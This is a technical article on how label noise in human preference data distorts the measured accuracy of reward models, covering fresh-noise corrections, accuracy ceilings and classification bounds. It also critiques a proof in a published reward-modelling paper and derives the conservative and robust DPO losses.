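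Even where the assumption holds, the result is sensitive to η. With m = 0.30, raising η from 0.23 to 0.27 lowers e from 0.13 to 0.065. A negative result means that η is too high, the sample is too small or the noise isn't fresh. A result between 0 and 1 doesn't rule out any of these problems.

Sampling error also grows, because the formula divides it by 1 − 2η. Lam and Stork worked out how many noisy test labels are worth one perfect label if the classifier and the labeller err independently. Comparing variances gives the ratio m(1 − m) / ((1 − 2η)² e(1 − e)). In the example this is 9.3, so 1,000 noisy labels measure e about as precisely as 107 perfect ones. With η = 0.05 and the same e, the ratio is about 1.7.

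### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Rearranging the fresh-noise formula gives the accuracy that a developer measures on noisy labels:

1 − m = (1 − η) − e(1 − 2η).

When η is below one half, agreement with the annotators is highest at e = 0, where it equals 1 − η. At η = 0.25, a perfect model scores 75% because it disagrees with the annotators on every pair they got wrong. No model can predict the noise in new labels well enough to do better. At this noise rate, each percentage point of true accuracy adds only half a point to the measured score, so two models that score 70% and 72% differ by four points in agreement with the true order.

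The ceiling applies to the expected score. On 1,000 test pairs, a perfect model's score would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it could reach 77% by luck. A score of 85% would be too high to explain by luck, and would suggest that η is lower than 0.25, that test labels have leaked into training, or that the annotators make mistakes a model can predict.

Dataset builders treat accuracy above a ceiling of this kind as a warning sign. In the *TASTE* dataset (2026), panels of five designers compare AI-generated graphic designs, and models predict the majority vote. One ceiling is the average rate at which a single designer matches the majority, 74.1%. A second assumes that a model is always right when the panel splits 5–0 or 4–1 and guesses when it splits 3–2. The paper treats accuracy above 78% as suspect, probably the result of leaked validation data or a misaligned ground truth.

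That second ceiling is a little too low, because close votes are sometimes predictable. If each designer independently prefers response A with probability 0.7, A wins 70% of the 3–2 splits, so a model that predicts A would do better than chance on them. The ceiling also measures agreement with the panel's majority rather than with the true order, so a model could reach it by learning whatever biases most designers share.

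### When some pairs are harder than others

Suppose annotators label half of the pairs perfectly and choose at random on the other half, perhaps because the responses are too technical for them. Then η is 0.25 overall. A reward model trained on these labels is right on every pair in the first half and performs at chance on the second, so e is also 0.25.

On the first half, the model and the annotators always agree. On the second half they disagree 50% of the time, since both are guessing. That makes m = 0.25, and the formula gives

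e = (0.25 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.

The correction gives an accuracy of 100% for a model that is wrong on 25% of pairs. If the errors were independent, the model and the annotators would both be wrong on 6.25% of pairs. Here they are both wrong on 12.5%, because all the mistakes fall in the same half of the pairs. The uncorrected m happens to equal the model's true accuracy, because the model is wrong on exactly half of the pairs that the annotators got wrong.

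Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the general formula. Write ηₓ for the annotator error rate on pair x and g(x) for the probability that the model is right on it. With two possible labels,

m = e(1 − 2η) + η + 2 Cov(g(x), ηₓ).

The covariance measures whether the model tends to be right where annotators tend to be wrong. In the example it is −1/16, which lowers m from 0.375 to 0.25. The covariance will usually be negative in practice, because pairs that are hard for people are often hard for a model trained on their labels. When it is negative, the correction overestimates the model's agreement with the true order.

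Cormack and Kołcz's email data show how large the effect can be. They had 80,476 messages, each with a carefully made reference label and labels from two web users. If we treat the reference labels as the truth, the first user as the annotator and the second user as the model, the first user is wrong on 6.9% of messages and the two users disagree on 10.1%. The fresh-noise formula then gives the second user an error rate of 3.7%, but the actual rate is 6.8%. Both users were wrong on 1,467 messages, compared with about 379 if their mistakes had been independent. Mistakes in the reference labels may explain some of the excess, but at the rate of roughly 0.5% that Cormack and Kołcz consider plausible, they would account for only about 400 messages.

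Under the Bradley-Terry model, the annotators' error rate is not constant, because they become less reliable as the utility gap narrows. In the earlier case, where utility differences follow a normal distribution with variance 1, η is 0.325. If a model's measured accuracy is one point below the 67.5% ceiling, the formula gives e = 0.01 / 0.35, or about 3%. But if all the model's mistakes are on the closest pairs, e can be as high as 18%, because annotators are nearly guessing on those pairs and a model that orders them wrongly disagrees with annotators only slightly more often than one that orders them correctly. Each such mistake loses little utility, since the gaps are all below about 0.23. A developer who cares about lost utility may therefore accept these mistakes, but the 3% figure would still understate how often the model is wrong about the true order.

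The correction works within a group of pairs if annotators have the same error rate on all of them. Suppose annotators are wrong on 5% of easy pairs and 40% of hard ones, the two groups are equally large, and the model is wrong on 2% and 35% of them. The measured m is 0.068 on the easy pairs and 0.47 on the hard ones, or 0.269 overall. One correction for the whole set gives e = 0.08. Separate corrections give 0.02 and 0.35, which average to the model's true error rate, 0.185. Correcting separately requires an η for each group, and it fails where annotators choose at random, because the denominator is then zero. In the half-and-half example, separating the groups shows that the model is perfect on the easy half, but its error rate on the other half could be anything.

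When pairs vary in difficulty, ranking models by their agreement with annotators can even put them in the wrong order. Suppose annotators are always right on half of the pairs and wrong 40% of the time on the rest. Model A is wrong on 10% of the easy pairs and none of the hard ones, so it has e = 0.05 and m = 0.25. Model B is wrong on none of the easy pairs and 30% of the hard ones, so it has e = 0.15 and m = 0.23. Model B agrees with the annotators more often than Model A, although it makes three times as many errors against the true order.

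Under constant fresh noise this can't happen, since m rises linearly with e. Toner and Storkey prove a converse, that only noise that is uniform, symmetric and mild enough to leave the true label the most likely one guarantees the right winner for every set of models and every data distribution. In one of their experiments, with 42% asymmetric noise, choosing a decision tree's depth by noisy accuracy lowered true accuracy by 18 points.

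Their results for neural networks were much better. They used noisy validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, and tested this with six loss functions on ten image datasets with various kinds of artificial noise. In 93% of settings, the final model did as well as one stopped with clean validation labels, or the difference was within the uncertainty. They say their theory doesn't explain this. The result suggests that noisy accuracy is often good enough to choose between checkpoints of one network, which is easier than ranking unrelated reward models or estimating e.

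### What classification theory guarantees

A theorem by Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, covers error rates that vary from case to case. It uses excess risk, which is a classifier's error rate minus the lowest rate that any classifier could reach. For any classifier,

true excess risk ≤ noisy excess risk / ((1 − 2ρ*)(1 − a*)).

The theorem places two conditions on the probabilities of a wrong label when the true class is 0 and when it is 1. For each case, the average of the two probabilities must be at most ρ*, which must be below one half. The constant a*, which must be below 1, limits how far the two may differ, and the limit is stricter where the true class is uncertain. If the chance of a wrong label depends only on the case's features, a* is zero.

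Preference pairs with a utility oracle are a simple instance. The pair fixes the true order, so a* can be zero and the lowest possible true error is zero, which makes the true excess risk equal to e. If annotators are right more often than wrong on every pair, the best predictor of their labels is the true order, which disagrees with them at rate η. The noisy excess risk is therefore m − η, and

m − η ≤ e ≤ (m − η) / (1 − 2ρ*),

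where ρ* is now the highest annotator error rate on any pair. The reason is short. A right prediction on pair x disagrees with the label with probability ηₓ, and a wrong one with probability 1 − ηₓ. Each wrong prediction thus adds 1 − 2ηₓ to the expected number of disagreements, which is at most 1 and at least 1 − 2ρ*.

The upper limit looks like the fresh-noise formula with the worst error rate in place of the average. For η = 0.25 and m = 0.30, a constant error rate gives e = 0.10, as before. If some pairs have error rates up to 0.40, e may be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25. If the highest rate is 0.45, the upper limit rises to 0.50. Pairs that annotators label at random have an error rate of one half, so the half-and-half example violates the condition and the theorem does not apply to it.

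A Bradley-Terry dataset with arbitrarily close pairs violates it too. Cannings and colleagues have a more flexible result that sets a few difficult cases aside, and Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, build on the same idea. They define the relative signal strength of a case as the certainty left in the noisy labels compared with the certainty in the clean ones. For a preference pair this is 1 − 2ηₓ, or zero if annotators are wrong at least half of the time. It is 0.8 for a pair with a 10% error rate and 0.2 for one with a 40% error rate. For any threshold κ above zero,

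e ≤ (share of pairs with signal strength at or below κ) + (noisy excess risk) / κ.

In the running example, if 10% of pairs have an error rate of 40% or more, setting κ = 0.2 gives e ≤ 0.10 + 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.35.

Zhu and colleagues use this to study training that ignores label noise altogether. The learner picks, from a fixed class of classifiers, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the noisy labels. Let ε be the share of cases with a signal strength at or below κ. The expected true excess risk is then at most

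ε + a term of order (1/κ) × √(V/n), up to logarithms,

where n is the number of labels and V measures the complexity of the class. The class must contain the best predictor of the noisy labels. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, with two possible labels, no method can guarantee less than ε/2 plus a term of order (1/κ) × √(1/n) across all problems with the same ε and κ. Ignoring the noise is therefore close to the best possible strategy for a learner who has only noisy labels and knows nothing more about where they fail.

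This ε is a share of pairs, not an error rate, so it is 0.5 in the half-and-half example, although η is 0.25. The lower bound is 0.25, which is the true error of the model that guessed on the second half. No method can guarantee a lower error, however many more labels the same annotators provide. The upper bound is higher, at 0.5, because a learner that doesn't know which pairs are unreliable may do worse on them than guessing.

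Near-optimal here means near-optimal on the worst problem in a large family. A developer who knows, for instance, that annotators favour long answers may be able to do better, because the theorem doesn't assume that knowledge. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, reach a similar conclusion with fewer restrictions on the noise. Ordinary training is optimal up to a constant factor, but an error proportional to the noise rate can remain no matter how much data there is, because labels may be wrong more often than right on some cases. Their upper bound is loose. If every label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the bound allows an extra error of up to 0.6, which is worse than guessing. Under fresh noise at that rate, the extra error can fall to zero.

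All of these bounds apply to the trained model and depend on its noisy excess risk being small, which some methods never achieve. Cannings and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels in a simulation where one class was nine times as common as the other. As the data grew, nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines came close to the best possible true error of 7%, but a gap remained for linear discriminant analysis.

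### The correction in TripScore

In *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) apply the fresh-noise correction to an evaluator of travel plans. They asked 203 travel experts to compare 1,468 pairs of itineraries, with three experts judging each pair. An expert could choose either itinerary or say that neither was good enough. Two experts gave the same answer 71.69% of the time on average. The evaluator, a scoring formula with weights fitted to the experts' choices, agreed with them 60.29% of the time.

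With three possible answers, two disagreements no longer have to cancel, because the model and the expert can both be wrong in different ways. Qu and colleagues assume that every expert is right with the same probability r, independently of the others, and that mistakes are split evenly between the two wrong answers. Two experts then agree with probability r² + (1 − r)²/2. Setting this equal to 0.7169 gives r = 0.839, so η is 0.161. (Inferring η from agreement between annotators has problems of its own.) If the evaluator is right with probability q, it agrees with an expert with probability

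qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)/2.

Setting this equal to 0.6029 gives q ≈ 0.689. The corrected accuracy is 68.9%, almost nine points above the measured one.

Most of that gain arises because the 60.29% is agreement with the majority vote of three experts, while the formula uses the accuracy of a single expert. Under the paper's assumptions, the majority is right about 96% of the time when there is one. Replacing 0.839 with 0.96 gives a corrected figure of about 62%. The corrected figure also depends on the number of possible answers. Qu and colleagues measured the 60.29% only on pairs where the majority chose one of the itineraries, and their evaluator rarely produces ties, so two classes may describe that comparison better. Using two classes with the single-expert accuracy would give 65.2%.

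Sampling error adds further uncertainty. Qu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 53.4% to 66.7% for the measured agreement, which their correction would turn into roughly 60% to 77%. They also divide 0.689 by 0.839 and report that the evaluator reaches 82.1% of the human reliability ceiling. The ratio compares the evaluator with a typical expert, but 0.839 isn't an upper limit for corrected accuracy, since a perfect evaluator would reach 119%.

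As a check on the assumptions, the paper predicts how often all three experts agree. The formula is r³ + (1 − r)³/4, for which the paper prints 0.594, although r = 0.839 gives 0.592. The observed rate was 0.590. The match looks impressive, but the pairwise figure had already settled most of it. If A is the average pairwise agreement and D is the share of pairs on which all three experts give different answers, then

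rate of full agreement = (3A − 1 + D) / 2,

whatever the experts' error rates. With A = 0.7169, this is 0.575 plus half of D. The check therefore tests only whether the assumptions predict D, and they do so fairly well, with 3.3% predicted and 2.9% observed.

A very different account of the experts would pass the same check. Suppose they all agree on 48% of pairs, choose at random between two answers on 39%, and choose at random among all three on 13%. This gives a pairwise agreement of 0.718 and a full agreement of 0.592, both within 0.002 of the observed rates. Difficulty would then vary as sharply as in the half-and-half example, and a single correction for all pairs would be wrong. The check also doesn't use the evaluator's predictions, so it can't show whether the evaluator and the experts make their mistakes on the same itineraries.

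## Checking a published guarantee: the order-consistency proposition

A developer who can measure only a reward model's agreement with annotators would like a theorem for inferring its agreement with the true order. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, ICLR 2025) offers one. The proposition is true, but the proof doesn't work because the premise uses ε for the model's disagreement with annotators and a later step uses it for disagreement with the true order. Sun and colleagues' longer 2024 paper on Bradley-Terry models contains the same proposition and proof.

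### What the proposition states

Sun and colleagues start from the use of a reward model. For best-of-N sampling, any model that ranks responses correctly makes the right choice, whatever its scores are. They therefore ask only for the right order. (This is enough for best-of-N, but not for every kind of optimisation. In the idealised solution for reinforcement learning, doubling all the scores has the same effect as doubling the optimisation strength.)

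The paper writes the annotator's label as h and the model's order as Ĥ; here they are H and M, respectively. As before, annotators label a pair correctly with probability ξ(Δr), which lies between 0.5 and 1 and rises with the utility gap Δr. Sun and colleagues define order consistency as P(M = H), the probability that the model's order matches the annotator's label. They call it a loss, although higher values are better.

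The premise is that, for some δ between 0 and 1 and some ε below 3/20,

P(M = H) ≥ 1 − δε.

The first conclusion concerns pairs with a given utility gap. For gaps that together cover at least a share 1 − δ of all pairs,

P(M = O | Δr) ≥ (1 − ε)ξ² + ε(1 − ξ)².

The second concerns all pairs together and needs a further condition. If ξ(Δr) is at least √(1 − 3ε + ε²) + ε on all but a share κ of pairs, then

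P(M = O) ≥ 1 − 4ε − κ − δ.

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the premise requires the model to agree with 99.5% of labels. The further condition requires annotators to be right at least 97.3% of the time. If they fall short of that on 5% of pairs, the final guarantee is 1 − 0.2 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.65.

In this proposition, δ is a share of pairs, whereas in many theorems it is the chance of an unlucky training sample. The premise covers the whole population of pairs and labels, so agreement with the training labels doesn't establish the premise.

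The first step of the proof is correct. It applies Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average, to the disagreement rate at a given gap, P(M ≠ H | Δr). This rate averages at most δε over all pairs. If more than a share δ of pairs had gaps with a rate of ε or higher, those pairs alone would push the average above δε. In the example, the average is at most 0.5%, so no more than 10% of pairs can have gaps at which the model disagrees with 5% or more of the labels.

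### The two cases in the proof

Sun and colleagues next fix a gap at which the disagreement rate is below ε, and consider separately the pairs that the annotator got right and wrong:

- When the annotator is right, the model agrees with the label with probability at least 1 − ε. They write p_correct ≥ (1 − ε)ξ.
- When the annotator is wrong, the model agrees with the label with probability at most ε. They write p_incorrect ≤ ε(1 − ξ).

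The second case doesn't follow from the premise. Suppose ξ = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, and take 1,000 pairs with this gap. Annotators label 800 of them correctly and 200 incorrectly, and the model disagrees with at most 50 of the 1,000 labels. Even if all 50 disagreements fall on wrong labels, the model still matches the other 150 wrong labels. So when the annotator is wrong, the model agrees with the annotator at least 75% of the time, but the proof puts this rate at no more than 5%.

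Any model that satisfies the premise at this gap repeats at least a fraction 1 − ε/(1 − ξ) of the annotators' wrong labels. That fraction can be as low as ε only if the annotators' error rate, 1 − ξ, is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is 5.3% for ε = 0.05.

The first case is also slightly too strong. If all 50 disagreements fell on the 800 correct labels, the model would agree with only 750 of them, or 93.75%, which is less than the 95% required for the proof.

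Both cases would be correct for a different model that contradicts the true order on at most 5% of pairs and errs independently of the annotator. Such a model would agree with at least 95% of the annotator's correct labels and at most 5% of the wrong ones, since it agrees with a wrong label only when it makes the same mistake. But with an error rate of exactly 5%, it would agree with 760 of the correct labels and 10 of the wrong ones, or 77% of all labels, and the premise requires 95%. So the premise is about m, while the case of the wrong annotator fits a small e.

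### How the proof combines the cases

Sun and colleagues combine the cases in the equation

P(M = O | Δr) = p_correct × ξ + p_incorrect × (1 − ξ),

and substitute their two bounds to get (1 − ε)ξ² + ε(1 − ξ)². There are three more mistakes here.

The bound on p_correct already includes ξ, the chance that the annotator is right, and the equation multiplies by ξ again. For example, a model that copies every label is right exactly when the annotator is. At ξ = 0.7 it is right on 70% of pairs, but with ε = 0 the formula gives 0.7² = 0.49.

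The second term counts the wrong event. When the annotator's label is wrong, the model matches the true order only if it disagrees with that label, so the term should contain the probability that the model disagrees with a wrong label.

Finally, the proof has only an upper bound on p_incorrect, but it substitutes this into a lower bound on the sum. A quantity that is at most 0.01 may be smaller, so we can't add 0.01 to a guaranteed minimum.

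Perhaps Sun and colleagues had a simpler argument in mind. Suppose the model departs from right and wrong labels equally often, at a rate of at most ε. It is then right if it keeps a correct label or reverses a wrong one, which gives

P(M = O | Δr) ≥ (1 − ε)ξ + ε(1 − ξ),

or 0.77 in the example. This looks like the printed bound without the repeated factors. But it needs an assumption that the proposition doesn't make, and a trained model may well not satisfy it. If annotators' mistakes are random, a good model contradicts wrong labels much more often than correct ones.

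### A direct proof

The proposition can do without the two cases. The model can be wrong about a pair only if it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong, so its error rate is at most the sum of those two probabilities. At a gap where the disagreement rate is below ε,

P(M = O | Δr) ≥ ξ − ε.

To compare this with the printed bound, expand the latter:

(1 − ε)ξ² + ε(1 − ξ)² = ξ² − εξ² + ε − 2εξ + εξ² = ξ² − 2εξ + ε.

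Subtracting it from the direct bound leaves

(ξ − ε) − (ξ² − 2εξ + ε) = ξ(1 − ξ) − 2ε(1 − ξ) = (1 − ξ)(ξ − 2ε).

Since ξ is at least 0.5 and ε is below 0.15, neither factor is negative. The printed bound is therefore never above the direct one, so the first conclusion follows by the same Markov step.

Without more assumptions, ξ − ε is the best possible lower bound on the model's accuracy, because a model can fall to that level by repeating every annotator mistake and contradicting only correct labels. The premise also limits the model's accuracy to at most ξ + ε, which it can reach only if every disagreement with the annotators corrects a wrong label. In the example, the annotators are right 80% of the time, so the model's accuracy lies between 75% and 85%.

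The second conclusion also survives. Its condition says that ξ − ε ≥ √(1 − 3ε + ε²). Squaring both sides and simplifying gives

ξ² − 2εξ + ε ≥ 1 − 2ε.

Sun and colleagues claim only 1 − 4ε at this point, so they could have given 1 − 2ε − κ − δ as the final bound. The bound fails on at most a share δ of pairs because of the Markov step and on at most a share κ because of the annotators, so subtracting both is valid.

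The direct argument gives far more if applied to all pairs at once. The overall guarantee is then

P(M = O) ≥ 1 − m − η,

which is the upper limit on e from the general identity. Take the earlier example with ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and κ = 0.05. Annotators are wrong on at most 2.7% of the pairs that meet the condition and at most half of the rest, so η is at most about 0.05. With m at most 0.005, the model is right on at least 94% of pairs. The printed guarantee from the same assumptions is 65%.

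### The two readings of ε

If ε did bound the model's disagreement with the true order, the premise would be P(M = O) ≥ 1 − δε. On the gaps that pass the Markov step, the conclusion would be P(M = O | Δr) ≥ 1 − ε. Annotator accuracy would not appear in it, because comparing the model with the true order doesn't involve annotators. The proposition would also be pointless, since it would assume the agreement it is meant to establish.

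The table gives the guaranteed accuracy at a single gap for ε = 0.05.

| Annotator accuracy ξ | Printed bound | Direct bound, ε for model and annotator | Bound if ε were for model and true order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

With perfect annotators, the label always matches the true order, so the two readings of the error parameter agree. They differ more as annotators become less accurate. At ξ = 0.7, the Bradley-Terry probability for the two replies to the professor, the printed bound is below the accuracy of a coin toss.

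Sun and colleagues almost certainly meant ε to measure disagreement with the annotator. Their definition of order consistency compares the model with the label h, and they describe the resulting objective as observable, in contrast to the true order. The start of the proof also refers to how well the model approximates the annotator. The mistake still matters to anyone who quotes the result, because a reader who took ε for model-oracle disagreement would expect 95% accuracy in every row, whereas at ξ = 0.8 the premise rules out anything above 85%.

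### When the premise can hold

The function ξ specifies what proportion of labels are correct at a given utility gap, but not whether the mistakes are systematic or random and independent for each label. The proposition covers both cases, but its premise is much harder to satisfy when the mistakes are random.

Under fresh noise, a model's agreement with new labels can't exceed 1 − η, so the premise requires δε to be at least η. Because δ is below 1 and ε is below 0.15, no model can satisfy the premise if annotators are wrong on 15% or more of pairs.

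The same limit applies at each gap. If the disagreement rate at a gap is below ε, annotators must be right more than 1 − ε of the time there. The example with ξ = 0.8 and ε = 0.05 therefore can't occur under fresh noise, but ξ = 0.97 with ε = 0.05 can. For those values, the fresh-noise formula gives an accuracy of at least 97.9%, compared with 92% from the direct bound and 89% from the printed one.

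The premise is easy to meet when errors are systematic. If annotators always mislabel the same fifth of the pairs and the model learns the pattern behind these errors, it can agree with every label, so the premise holds for any ε and δ. The model is then wrong on a fifth of the pairs, so its accuracy is 0.8. As ε approaches zero, the direct bound approaches this value, while the printed bound approaches 0.64.

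Sun and colleagues conclude that optimising agreement with the annotations also optimises agreement with the golden reward, their term for the true utility. A better argument for this than their proposition requires annotators to be right more often than wrong on every pair. The true order is then the best predictor of their labels, and the excess-risk bounds of Cannings and colleagues apply. The assumption about ξ is too weak for this argument, because it only requires annotators to be right at least half the time on average over pairs with the same gap. In the example of the mislabelled fifth, they meet that requirement but are always wrong on some pairs.

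### Agreement of 95% with annotators who are wrong 5% of the time

Suppose a reward model agrees with 95% of held-out labels, and annotators are known to be wrong on 5% of pairs. A developer who wants to use the proposition must first split the disagreement of 0.05 into δ × ε. A small ε makes δ large, and the final bound subtracts both. The best choice is ε ≈ 0.112 and δ ≈ 0.447, which gives

1 − 4 × 0.112 − 0.447 ≈ 0.11,

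before subtracting κ. The stronger version with 2ε raises this to about 0.37. The direct bound is 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.90. Under fresh noise, the formula from the previous section gives e = 0 and an accuracy of 1, because the model already agrees with the labels as often as any model could.

The 0.11 figure holds only if κ is zero, which requires annotators to be right at least 93.5% of the time at almost every gap. A constant error rate of 5% meets this requirement. But if annotators are always right on the half of the pairs with the widest gaps and wrong 10% of the time on the rest, η is still 0.05 and κ becomes 0.5. The printed bound then falls below zero, while the direct bound remains 0.90.

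For a general disagreement rate m below 9%, the best split gives a final bound of 1 − 4√m − κ. Even with κ = 0, this bound is positive only if the model agrees with more than 93.75% of labels, and it exceeds one half only if agreement is above 98.4%. A guarantee of 90% would require agreement with 99.94% of labels, from annotators who are right about 99.4% of the time on nearly all pairs. No developer is likely to have such data. With such data, the direct bound would already put the model's accuracy above 99%, so the theorem would add little.

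### Simulated annotators and their error rates

The experiments in the paper don't depend on the proof. Sun and colleagues used open-source reward models as the golden reward, and simulated annotators who label a pair correctly with probability

ξ(Δr) = σ(βΔr).

Here β measures the annotators' ability. They guess at random when β = 0 and approach perfect accuracy as β grows. The table gives Sun and colleagues' figures for two responses whose utilities are independent and normally distributed with variance v each, next to shares recalculated with 2v, the correct variance of the difference between the utilities.

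| β²v | Printed share of correct labels | Recalculated share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| 4 | 77.8% | 82.8% |
| 10 | 84.3% | 88.3% |

The correction doesn't affect the point of the example, which is that developers can get better labels from more able annotators or from pairs of responses that differ more in quality.

In their experiments, Sun and colleagues counted the wrong labels directly. They took prompts from two Anthropic datasets, Harmless and Helpful, each with about 42,000 training prompts and 2,300 test prompts. They generated responses with Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra fine-tuning on demonstrations. In the main test of label quality, they trained every reward model on 40,000 labelled pairs and ran each set-up with five random seeds.

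### Classifiers and Bradley-Terry models

The paper compares the usual Bradley-Terry reward model, which learns from both responses in a pair together, with a plain classifier. The classifier takes one response at a time and predicts whether the annotator chose it, and its log-odds serve as the score. These scores can rank responses correctly because the annotator chooses better responses more often when the alternatives come from the same pool.

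Sun and colleagues justify the classifier with a union bound, but they apply it to the probability of being right, which puts an upper limit on the quantity that training should raise. The bound does work for errors, because the chance that the classifier is wrong about at least one of the two responses is at most the sum of its chances of being wrong about each.

Sun and colleagues trained the Bradley-Terry model as a small neural network. For the classifier, they used a similar network and also LightGBM, a decision-tree method. All the models took Gemma 2B embeddings as input. They report the following error rates and results.

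| β | Wrong labels, Harmless | Wrong labels, Helpful | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 38% | Classifiers in general |
| 0.7 | 33% | 34% | Classifiers in general |
| 1 | 28% | 30% | Classifiers in general |
| 3 | 14% | 14% | Bradley-Terry, or about equal |
| 5 | 9% | 9% | Bradley-Terry, or about equal |
| 10 | 5% | 5% | Bradley-Terry, or about equal |

They also varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000 at β = 1, and the classifiers were consistently ahead. Classifiers already had the advantage at that noise level, so this comparison doesn't show what more data would do with cleaner labels.

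They explain the classifiers' advantage by saying that a response's average chance of winning varies less than its chance against a particular rival, and so is easier to learn. The average does vary less, but it doesn't follow that it is easier to learn, because the variation that the classifier no longer has to predict becomes noise in its labels. For example, if a response always beats the weaker half of its rivals and always loses to the stronger half, a model that sees both responses can predict every label, but for the classifier each label is a coin toss. The classifiers' robustness to noise is an interesting empirical result that still lacks a good explanation.

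The proposition's premise can hold in only three of these six conditions. The simulated errors are drawn at random for each label, so no model could agree with enough new labels at β = 1 or below. At β = 3 the premise can just hold, but δ would have to be above 0.93, and the first conclusion would then be guaranteed to cover only about 7% of pairs. The final bound is negative at β = 5. At β = 10 it is at most 0.11 before subtracting κ, which is about 0.19 if utility differences are roughly normal. The reward models still improved the chosen responses in many of these conditions, so the proposition can't explain their success.

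### Comparing responses to different prompts

Because wrong labels are more common on close pairs, Sun and colleagues also tried widening the gaps by comparing responses to different prompts. At β = 1 with 40,000 pairs, reward models trained on these comparisons chose better responses than those trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt.

Cross-prompt comparisons helped more when the responses in same-prompt pairs were similar. When both responses came from the middle of a ranking of ten, training on same-prompt pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt pairs helped a great deal. They offered little advantage when the same-prompt pairs consisted of the best and worst of the ten. Randomly chosen pairs had gaps close to those of the similar pairs, which suggests that ordinary preference data may have the same problem.

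The simulation applies the same function ξ to both kinds of comparison. A reward model can subtract any two scores, but a person may find it much harder to say whether an apology to a professor is better than an answer about tax law. Human annotators could therefore lose some of the accuracy they gain from wider gaps.

### Success measured against the oracle

For all these results, the language model generated 500 responses to each test prompt and the trained reward model picked one. Sun and colleagues then measured how much the golden reward of the chosen response improved over the base model. They used this best-of-N method partly because it is stable and needs no tuning, and partly because fine-tuning a language model for each of more than 12,000 runs would have taken too much computation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) defends best-of-N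 as a reliable way to evaluate reward models, on the grounds that it performs competitively with reinforcement learning.

This measures success against the oracle, so wrong labels can't distort it as they distort accuracy on held-out labels. But it doesn't measure e. With 500 responses there are 124,750 pairs. A reward model that ranks the worst response first and the rest correctly gets 499 pairs wrong, so its e is 0.4%, yet it picks the worst response. A model that ranks the best response first and the rest at random has an e close to 50%, yet it always picks the best response. Even a tight bound on P(M = O) would not predict the outcome of best-of-500 unless we know something about where in the ranking the mistakes fall.

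The golden reward also generated the labels, with random mistakes added. The simulated annotators therefore had no shared habits that a reward model could learn, so the experiments show only how well the methods cope with random noise.

A guarantee can use the oracle in the same way and do without any premise about agreement with labels. Aouad and colleagues consider responses whose true utilities are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. A policy learns from n comparisons and may diverge from its starting point by at most K, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They prove that its average gain in true utility is at most

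s × √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pn))),

where p is the probability that a given response is a candidate answer to the prompt. The limit is the same for perfect labels and for Bradley-Terry labels.

Their proof that a policy can come close to this limit shows how learning succeeds despite many wrong labels. They compare every pair among about √(2n) responses and score each response by its share of wins. With n = 300,000 comparisons, each of 774 responses would be compared 773 times, enough for random mistakes to mostly average out. The resulting scores still disagree with many individual labels. In Aouad and colleagues' experimental data, 33.6% of labels contradict the oracle, so no model could agree with more than about 66% of new labels. Sun and colleagues' premise requires more than 85%.

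## Setting a flip rate in the training loss

A developer who suspects that some labels are wrong can correct for them by setting a flip rate ε in the training loss. The correction works only if ε measures what the formula assumes it measures. The two best-known formulas come from work on direct preference optimisation, but they also apply to ordinary reward models.

### Direct preference optimisation

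DPO does without a separate reward model by using the idealised solution in which the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β). (A larger β now keeps the model closer to its starting point, the reverse of its role in the earlier formula.) Solving for r gives β times the log of the ratio between the response's new and starting probabilities, plus a constant that is the same for all responses to the prompt. The constant cancels in a comparison, so the model's reward gap between two responses is

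u = β log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)),

where π₀ is the starting model. DPO minimises −log σ(u), which is the usual reward-model loss, by adjusting the language model itself. When it appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open-source tools, as Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on the subject.

### The conservative loss and the unbiased loss

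The ordinary loss on the recorded label is L₊ = −log σ(u), and the loss on the opposite label is L₋ = −log σ(−u). If the annotator chooses with the Bradley-Terry probability and a recording error then reverses the choice with probability ε, the model's probability for the recorded label is (1 − ε)σ(u) + εσ(−u). A developer could minimise the negative log of this noisy-label likelihood.

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses a simpler loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive it from the fact that the log of an average is never below the average of the logs. The negative log-likelihood is therefore at most

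cDPO loss = (1 − ε)L₊ + εL₋.

Label smoothing gives the same formula. This standard technique treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε rather than with certainty.

Chowdhury and colleagues' own method, robust DPO (rDPO), has a different aim. Its loss should equal, on average over the random flips, the loss that the unflipped label would have given. Let a be the corrected loss if the label survives and b the corrected loss if it flips. The requirement has to hold whichever response the annotator chose, which gives two equations:

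(1 − ε)a + εb = L₊

(1 − ε)b + εa = L₋

Multiplying the first by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, leaves

rDPO loss = a = ((1 − ε)L₊ − εL₋) / (1 − 2ε).

Since L₋ = L₊ + u, both formulas are the ordinary loss with one extra term:

cDPO loss = L₊ + εu

rDPO loss = L₊ − εu / (1 − 2ε)

So cDPO discourages large reward gaps and rDPO encourages them. At ε = 0.1, the extra term is 0.1u for cDPO and −0.125u for rDPO, and at ε = 0.4 these become 0.4u and −2u.

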